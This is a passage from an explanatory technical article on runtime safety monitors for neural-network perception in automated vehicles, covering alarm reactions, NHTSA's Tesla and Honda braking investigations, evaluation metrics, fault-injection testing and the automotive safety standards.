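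The car can also begin to react before confirmation. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared from the first flag, and the braking takes effect immediately, it stops for the pedestrian after about 18.7 metres. If the next frames show no error, it has lost only about 2 km/h. This works only if single flags are much rarer than one every ten seconds. Otherwise, the passengers would feel frequent small jolts. Uber's one-second suppression of braking would use up far more distance, 14 metres at 50 km/h.

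### From wider margins to a minimal risk manoeuvre

The mildest reaction is to widen the safety margins, for example by following the car ahead at three seconds instead of two or leaving more room beside a parked van. This does little harm when the alarm is wrong, so it suits low confidence scores, large predicted variances and alarms from learned monitors, which are often false.

If the monitor can identify which source is wrong, the car can stop using that source. This suits a frozen camera, an outdated object list or one network that disagrees with several others. In the dependability cage described by Aslam and colleagues, the function monitor excludes the deviating network before the software merges the object lists. It also records the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs for developers to use in retraining. Excluding a source, like majority voting, can remove a real object that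 only that source detected. It also leaves fewer sources to check against each other, so the car should drive more cautiously until the excluded one recovers.

Slowing down is a suitable response to alarms about conditions, such as fog, glare, a dirty lens or generally unfamiliar images. In these cases the monitor has no particular wrong object to correct, but the car may detect the next obstacle late. With the delays and braking in the table, reducing speed from 30 to 20 metres per second halves the stopping distance from 74 to 37 metres. A slower car also records more frames before it reaches an obstacle, so the monitor has more time to confirm an alarm.

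When the output is unusable, the car has to switch to a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious function. Output is unusable when, for example, a path arrives too late, a steering command breaks a physical limit or an object is of a kind the network never learned. For the last case, Aslam and colleagues use a second monitor that checks for objects unlike those in the training data and switches from the networks to geometric detection with lidar. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the reaction to an unknown kind of object should not depend on a better estimate of its class, so running the same network again is not a fallback. Geometric detection avoids this problem but can't read a traffic light, so it is better suited to bridging a short period than to finishing the journey.

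Handing over to the driver takes longer than any of these reactions. Someone who has stopped watching the road may need several seconds to look up, understand the scene and act, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in five seconds. A handover therefore suits problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the roads it was designed for, or a sensor failure that the remaining sensors can cover for a while, but not a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. In a driver-assistance system, the driver is supposed to be watching already, so the system can warn at once, but still has to do so early enough for the driver to react.

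A car without a driver can ask for remote help. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, an operator in a control centre receives camera images and lidar data when the car can't resolve a problem itself. The operator can change the driving mode, stop the car, steer it remotely or send someone to it. The technical system regains responsibility only after the operator confirms that the problem is solved. Remote help also takes time and needs a data connection, so the car must first reach a safe state on its own.

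The last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stable, stopped state when it can't continue safely. It is suitable when the car loses several sensors, a fallback fails or the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs working perception for longer to get there. Emergency braking is a separate reaction for when a second source confirms an obstacle directly ahead. The car should then brake hard at once instead of trying milder reactions first.

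Engineers must also decide when the car returns to normal driving. If it speeds up as soon as an alarm ends, a score that hovers around the threshold will make it slow down and accelerate repeatedly. A common remedy is to make the alarm-free period required to end the reaction longer than the confirmation time required to start it.

### Why a bias alarm seldom leads to braking

A bias alarm is based on many comparisons, perhaps made over weeks, and gives little information about the current frame. The car is in no more danger when the sum crosses the threshold than it was the day before. Braking would not reduce the bias and would introduce a new risk.

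The best response to a constant offset is a correction. If a network places vans 1.5 metres too far away, the software can subtract 1.5 metres or a workshop can realign the camera. An automatic correction should have a limit, because a faulty reference would otherwise shift correct distances. Until someone establishes whether the network or the reference is wrong, the car can add 1.5 metres to its following distance.

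The manufacturer cannot subtract an unequal error rate in the same way. If a detector misses more children than adults, lowering the score threshold will recover some of the missed children but also produce more ghost objects. The manufacturer can instead restrict where or how fast the car drives, for example near schools or at night, until an update trained on better data is ready. A restriction is safer while the cause is unknown, because an update may create new errors elsewhere.

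Sudden, large offsets are the exception. If a stone knocks the camera sideways and the detected position of every object shifts by 5 metres, the car should immediately stop using the camera and slow down. If the remaining sensors are not enough for it to keep driving, it should make a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### Unneeded braking in production cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can demand recalls, investigated complaints that Tesla cars braked unexpectedly, without an obvious reason, while adaptive cruise control or another driver-assistance function was on. Drivers called this "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the end of the investigation, which covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

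At highway speed, the car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. These ranges imply an average deceleration of between 1.5 and 8.9 metres per second squared. If a following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 2 metres in the mildest case and almost 16 metres in the most severe. The most severe case would therefore cause a collision if the driver was following 15 metres behind.

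NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates but identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. These reports don't prove that shadows caused the braking, but a shadow that looks like an obstacle would look like one in frame after frame, so confirmation over time would offer little protection.

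Some of the data also matched Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so the decline does not reliably measure the updates' effect.

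NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

The Honda cases show that unneeded braking can be more harmful. They involve automatic emergency braking, which has to brake hard to work. In 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Accord and CR-V cars to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The investigation covered 2.99 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints and, across all sources, counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. These are allegations, and the braking may not have caused every crash.

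Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits, but many customers said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts are compatible with a fault that appears only in particular scenes.

On 24 July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) offered new software for 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. It attributes possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues" but does not mention the investigation, which had apparently not closed by autumn 2026. A second investigation, into 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars, also seems to have been open then. NHTSA began it in January 2025 with *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

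### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

NHTSA's other Tesla case concerns warnings that came too late or not at all. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. Tesla added a degradation detection system meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. When NHTSA closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleged more specifically that the degradation detection system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, so the investigation is largely about a monitor.

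NHTSA had by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the only planned reaction is a warning, a late alarm leaves the driver almost none of the fault-tolerant time interval.

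Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that crashes were undercounted because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. A crash rate can't be calculated either, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust.

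The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA. In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 groups of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one group, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction such as fog once it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how long it takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. Tesla must also state any braking or steering that the car begins by then. These times would show how the system divides its fault-tolerant time interval.

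NHTSA also asks which confidence value triggers each alert, how many of the cases the software flagged were real and how many were false, and whether drivers can dismiss the alert. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Drivers may take longer to notice a less prominent alert, although it makes false alarms less annoying.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. Raising a threshold to prevent phantom braking could have had that effect, but no published evidence shows that it did. We can't tell from the published counts which error should have concerned Tesla more. The phantom-braking case had thousands of incidents and no collisions, while the visibility case had few incidents but one death.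 NHTSA selected the visibility incidents because they were crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on driver alerts and false braking. The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

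## Testing the checks and arguing that they suffice

Before selling a car, a manufacturer should know how many of the monitor's alarms are real and how many errors the monitor misses. Developers usually summarise these results as a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or an AUROC, but these scores do not show whether the monitor makes the vehicle safer.

One reason is that the scores treat all errors alike. A pedestrian missed in the car's path counts as one error, and so does a loose box around a parked car. The scores also leave out the vehicle's reaction, so an alarm that comes too late for braking still counts as a success. AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable.

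### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that compare the whole system with and without its monitor:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor

availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it

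Each measure is an average over all test cases. Engineers have to decide how to score safety and progress, ideally basing the scores on the hazard analysis. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit should be penalized more heavily than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit.

Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images. In 10 of them it misses a pedestrian in the car's path, with a harm of 1 each. In the other 90 it misplaces a box around a parked car, with a harm of 0.01 each. The table compares two illustrative monitors by their totals over all 1,000 images.

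| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians caught | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Misplaced boxes caught | 80 of 90 | 20 of 90 |
| Detection rate | 82% | 28% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| Safety gain | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Residual hazard | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Availability cost | 18 images | 45 images |

Monitor A has better detection and false-alarm rates, but monitor B removes almost three times as much hazard. For both monitors, safety gain and residual hazard add up to 10.9, the hazard of the network alone. This sum is a useful check on published results.

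Guerin and colleagues also showed how much a monitor's test result depends on what is counted. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a box suddenly appeared in front of the car. They ran the simulation 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels.

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
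|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little loss when the results are counted by frame. When the same results are counted by run, it prevented four of eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The loss is so large partly because any alarm ended the run, so one early false alarm removed all the remaining frames. The car would probably lose less time in ordinary driving, where there are fewer image faults.

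False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of their experiments, a drone looks for a safe place to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a good landing site is dangerous. For a car, the safety score should likewise include the rear-end collisions that unneeded braking could cause.

### A comparison with random alarms

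A monitor that flags a random 40% of images will catch about 40% of the errors, so a monitor's detection rate means little unless it is compared with that of a random monitor that flags the same share of images. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested a random monitor alongside monitors that used weather, time of day and image quality to predict whether a YOLOv5 detector would miss an object in images from BDD100K.

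| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

The random monitor had the highest safety gain. The first two columns should have the same sum in every row, because every row uses the same detector, but the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47. The values in some rows were apparently divided by a different number of images, so small differences between monitors mean little.

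The fuzzy rules are Salvi and colleagues' own method, and their advantage is that people can read them. In a second test, which counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision with a stopped vehicle, the rules had a safety gain of zero. The published rates imply about 13 such misses. The neural network caught 11 of them but wrongly rejected 77% of all images. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety with little loss of availability, but in this second test the rules improved safety no more than a monitor that never raised an alarm, which would have lost no availability.

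### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the same three measures in their runway-detection experiment, which combined monitors of operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model behaviour. They trained a small YOLO detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

The first monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edge detail is extreme compared with the training images. The third rejects results when values in the detector's last layer fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

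| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Model behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected correct results on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because the combined gain nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. The match is loose, since that sum is 0.127 and the combined gain is closer to the 0.102 that three monitors would achieve if each caught errors independently.

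The three monitors together did only slightly better than random alarms. They rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas random rejection at that rate would have caught 41%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The model-behaviour monitor alone reduced this share to 18.1%, with about a fifth of the loss in availability. There is still good reason to monitor operating conditions, because nobody has evidence that the detector works outside them.

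When images were artificially corrupted with Gaussian noise or stronger defocus blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting nearly all of them. Under moderate frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable because such corruptions are rare. They may be rare when an aircraft approaches a runway, but a car can drive in fog for an hour.

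The measures carry over to road vehicles, as does the sensible order of the monitors, with input checks before the network runs, but the numerical results do not. Every test image was synthetic and contained exactly one runway, while a street scene can contain dozens of road users. An aircraft can usually break off an approach and try again, whereas a car in traffic has to react at once. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

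### Injected faults, recordings, simulation and silent running

In fault injection, engineers create errors to measure what a monitor catches. They might flip a bit in memory, shift the camera image, delay an object list or delete a pedestrian from it. They know exactly when each error starts and can repeat it with and without the monitor. But they can only inject faults they have thought of. Ferreira and colleagues advise testing every threat found in the safety analysis, because a monitor may detect one kind well and another badly.

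Recorded failures are errors the network really made, including ones nobody would have thought to inject. People have to find and label them, and engineers should not test the monitor on failures they used to tune it. A recording also can't show the effect of the car's reaction, because if the car had braked after the first alarm, all the later images would have been different.

A simulator can show this effect because the simulated car brakes and the scene changes in response. Engineers can also safely repeat a collision with a different threshold or reaction. But simulated images look different from real ones, so a network may make mistakes in the simulator that it would not make on the road, and vice versa.

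In silent running, often called shadow mode, the monitor runs in real cars and records its alarms but can't trigger a reaction. This is the best way to measure false alarms in ordinary traffic. If a monitor produces no false alarms in 3,000 hours, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one per 1,000 hours, provided the hours are typical of how people will use the car. Silent running doesn't reveal missed errors unless people also label random stretches of driving in which the monitor raised no alarm. And because the car never reacts, engineers can't learn from it how passengers and following drivers would cope if the car braked.

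### How many faults to inject

Suppose a monitor catches all n injected faults. If its true detection rate were 99%, the probability of this result would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 faults, so catching about 300 faults without a miss supports a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. A single miss considerably raises the number of faults needed.

| Detection rate to support | Faults needed with no miss | Faults needed with one miss |
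|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The faults have to be independent. Three hundred successive frames with the same glare are closer to one fault than to 300. Engineers also have to choose the number of faults in advance, since adding more until the result looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless.

The result applies only to the kinds of fault injected. Suppose all 300 faults are frozen images and dead pixels, and the monitor catches them all. If a fifth of the errors on the road come from glare and the monitor catches half of those, its real detection rate is about 90%. Supporting a 99% detection rate separately for each of twelve kinds of fault would take almost 3,600 faults. The 53 simulator runs by Guerin and colleagues average between four and five per kind. Catching all four faults of one kind would support a detection rate of only 47%.

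### Testing shared errors directly

Multiplying the error rates of two channels, or of a network and its monitor, is misleading if they fail together. The relevant figure is the share of the network's real errors that the monitor misses.

Injected faults can make the share of network errors that the monitor misses look too small. If engineers delete a pedestrian from the object list, the camera image still shows her clearly, so a monitor that reads the same image can easily detect the omission. When the network really misses a pedestrian, glare may hide her or she may look unlike anyone in the training data, and the monitor may miss her for the same reason. Suppose the network misses 1% of pedestrians, and the monitor misses 1% of the deleted ones but 30% of those the network really misses. The rate at which both miss a pedestrian, calculated from the injected faults, is 1 in 10,000, but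 the real rate is 30 in 10,000.

In the runway experiment, the model-behaviour monitor caught 20% of the detector's errors on ordinary images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The noise disturbed the detector's internal values, which the monitor uses as its input.

Engineers should identify everything the network and the monitor share, such as a camera, a processor, training data or a supplier of labels, and test what happens when each one fails. For instance, they can dazzle the shared camera, or leave wheelchair users out of the training data for both, and then test whether the monitor detects the network's misses. They also need a collection of the network's real misses, sorted by condition, to count how many the monitor fails to detect.

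### From test results to a safety argument

A safety argument links test results to the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Salvi and colleagues worked through an example in which a vehicle must detect a stopped car ahead. They sorted driving conditions into ten groups and excluded two in which the detector was unreliable. A monitor of operating conditions would have to enforce these exclusions on the road.

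For the remaining conditions, they estimated that the detector misses an object in 23% of frames. They assumed one stopped car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames per second. The car then moves 1.1 metres per frame, which gives 0.0022 stopped cars per frame. They also assumed that every miss causes a crash, so the crash rate is:

0.23 × 0.0022 = 0.0005 per frame

Taken literally, this means a crash about every 2 kilometres. The assumption is deliberately cautious, but it makes the result useless for deciding whether the car is safe. According to Salvi and colleagues, the tracking software loses the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash then requires five more. The probability of 14 misses in a row would be about one in a billion if misses were independent, but they are not, so the true figure lies between that and 23%. To narrow this range, engineers would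 have to measure how long misses last, which they can't do from single labelled images.

An argument like this also becomes outdated when the network changes. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to one network in one set of operating conditions. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that further training alters a network's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete.

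### What the standards ask

For random hardware faults, ISO 26262 uses diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. The usual levels are 60% (low), 90% (medium) and 99% (high). This measure works for memory chips because engineers know how they fail and roughly how often. Nobody has comparable knowledge of neural networks, so a claim of 99% coverage of a network's errors means little without a statement of which errors and conditions it includes.

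ISO/PAS 8800 largely lets manufacturers choose their safety measures. Under the requirements that Hawkins reproduces, they must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI errors and argue that those measures are effective. The measures can be architectural, developmental or both. A monitor is one possible architectural measure. Manufacturers must also test AI components both alone and in the integrated system, with pass/fail criteria for every test case. None of the requirements he lists sets a minimum detection rate.

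Hawkins applies these requirements to his traffic-sign detector, which must reach a mean average precision of 0.90 in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness. People who did not develop the detector assemble the test images and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They then increase artificial haze until the precision falls below 0.90. A monitor would also benefit from being tested by people who did not develop it, because developers tend to inject the faults they had in mind when they designed the monitor.

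ISO's published contents list shows examples of architectural measures in clause 10. ISO's August 2024 draft lists technical safety measures and field data collection in clause 14, which covers operation. Annex G of the draft has headings for architectural redundancy, confidence calibration and "monitoring multiple scores". The last two come under training measures, so "multiple scores" may refer to scores watched during training rather than a check in the moving vehicle. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

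Two further documents are voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI in all industries and, as a technical report, sets no requirements. ISO and IEC later began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to build on it. The AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, treats intercepting model errors and estimating uncertainty as parts of reliability.

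Carmakers must follow different rules depending on where they sell the car. In late 2024, Ullrich and colleagues wrote that AI regulation varies greatly around the world, which adds a hurdle for products intended for several markets.

### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO first planned to revise ISO/PAS 8800 by splitting it into two new specifications. It abandoned the proposal for the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, in March 2026, and says it has also dropped the proposal for the first.

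On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for two full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. The new scope refers to "AI errors", where the 2024 document lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Registration is an early stage, so the 2024 document is likely to remain the reference for some time.

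Two technical reports are also in preparation, both begun on 2 June 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* is more relevant to monitors because it could lead to common measures for comparing them. The other is *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

### Can a check justify lower demands on the network?

Under ISO 26262, developers can divide safety requirements between independent components. Some would like to do this for perception networks, as Moller and colleagues do for planners. The monitor would meet a high integrity level, such as ASIL D, and the network would need only ordinary quality management (QM), the category below ASIL A.

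There is a reasonable case for this. A high integrity level requires, among other things, careful reviews of the design and code, but nobody can review millions of learned weights in the same way. Effort spent on a small checker that people can understand may therefore improve safety more.

The main objection is that an integrity level does not measure how often a network is wrong. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, criticises the belief that a component rated QM can't cause a serious hazard. Its example is a driver-assistance function that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. A car on a similar road next to the motorway may get its position wrong and offer the function there, and the driver may accept.

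Under ISO 26262, they rate the unintended activation QM, based on its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver can control it. ISO 21448 requires further assessment of the same hazard, because both its severity and the difficulty of controlling it are above zero. The network's performance limits must therefore be analysed despite the QM rating.

This is persuasive, but it leaves open whether a monitor can compensate for a weaker network. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk in their example is too high and do not measure it. Part of their remedy is itself an output check. If confidence in the car's location falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

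The arithmetic limits how far a monitor can compensate:

rate of dangerous errors = network's error rate × share the monitor misses

Suppose the target is at most one undetected dangerous error per million hours. If the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, the monitor may miss at most one in 1,000 of them. Supporting that claim takes a test with about 3,000 independent faults and no misses, which is demanding but feasible. If the network makes a dangerous error every hour, the monitor may miss only one in a million, and the test would need about 3 million faults. The network's own error rate therefore has to be low, whatever its integrity level.

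Assigning the network a lower integrity level is easiest to defend when the monitor has its own sensor and software and engineers have shown which errors it catches in time. The geometric lidar algorithm of Bansal and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions for obstacles within its proven range. A monitor that reads the network's own activations does not meet them.
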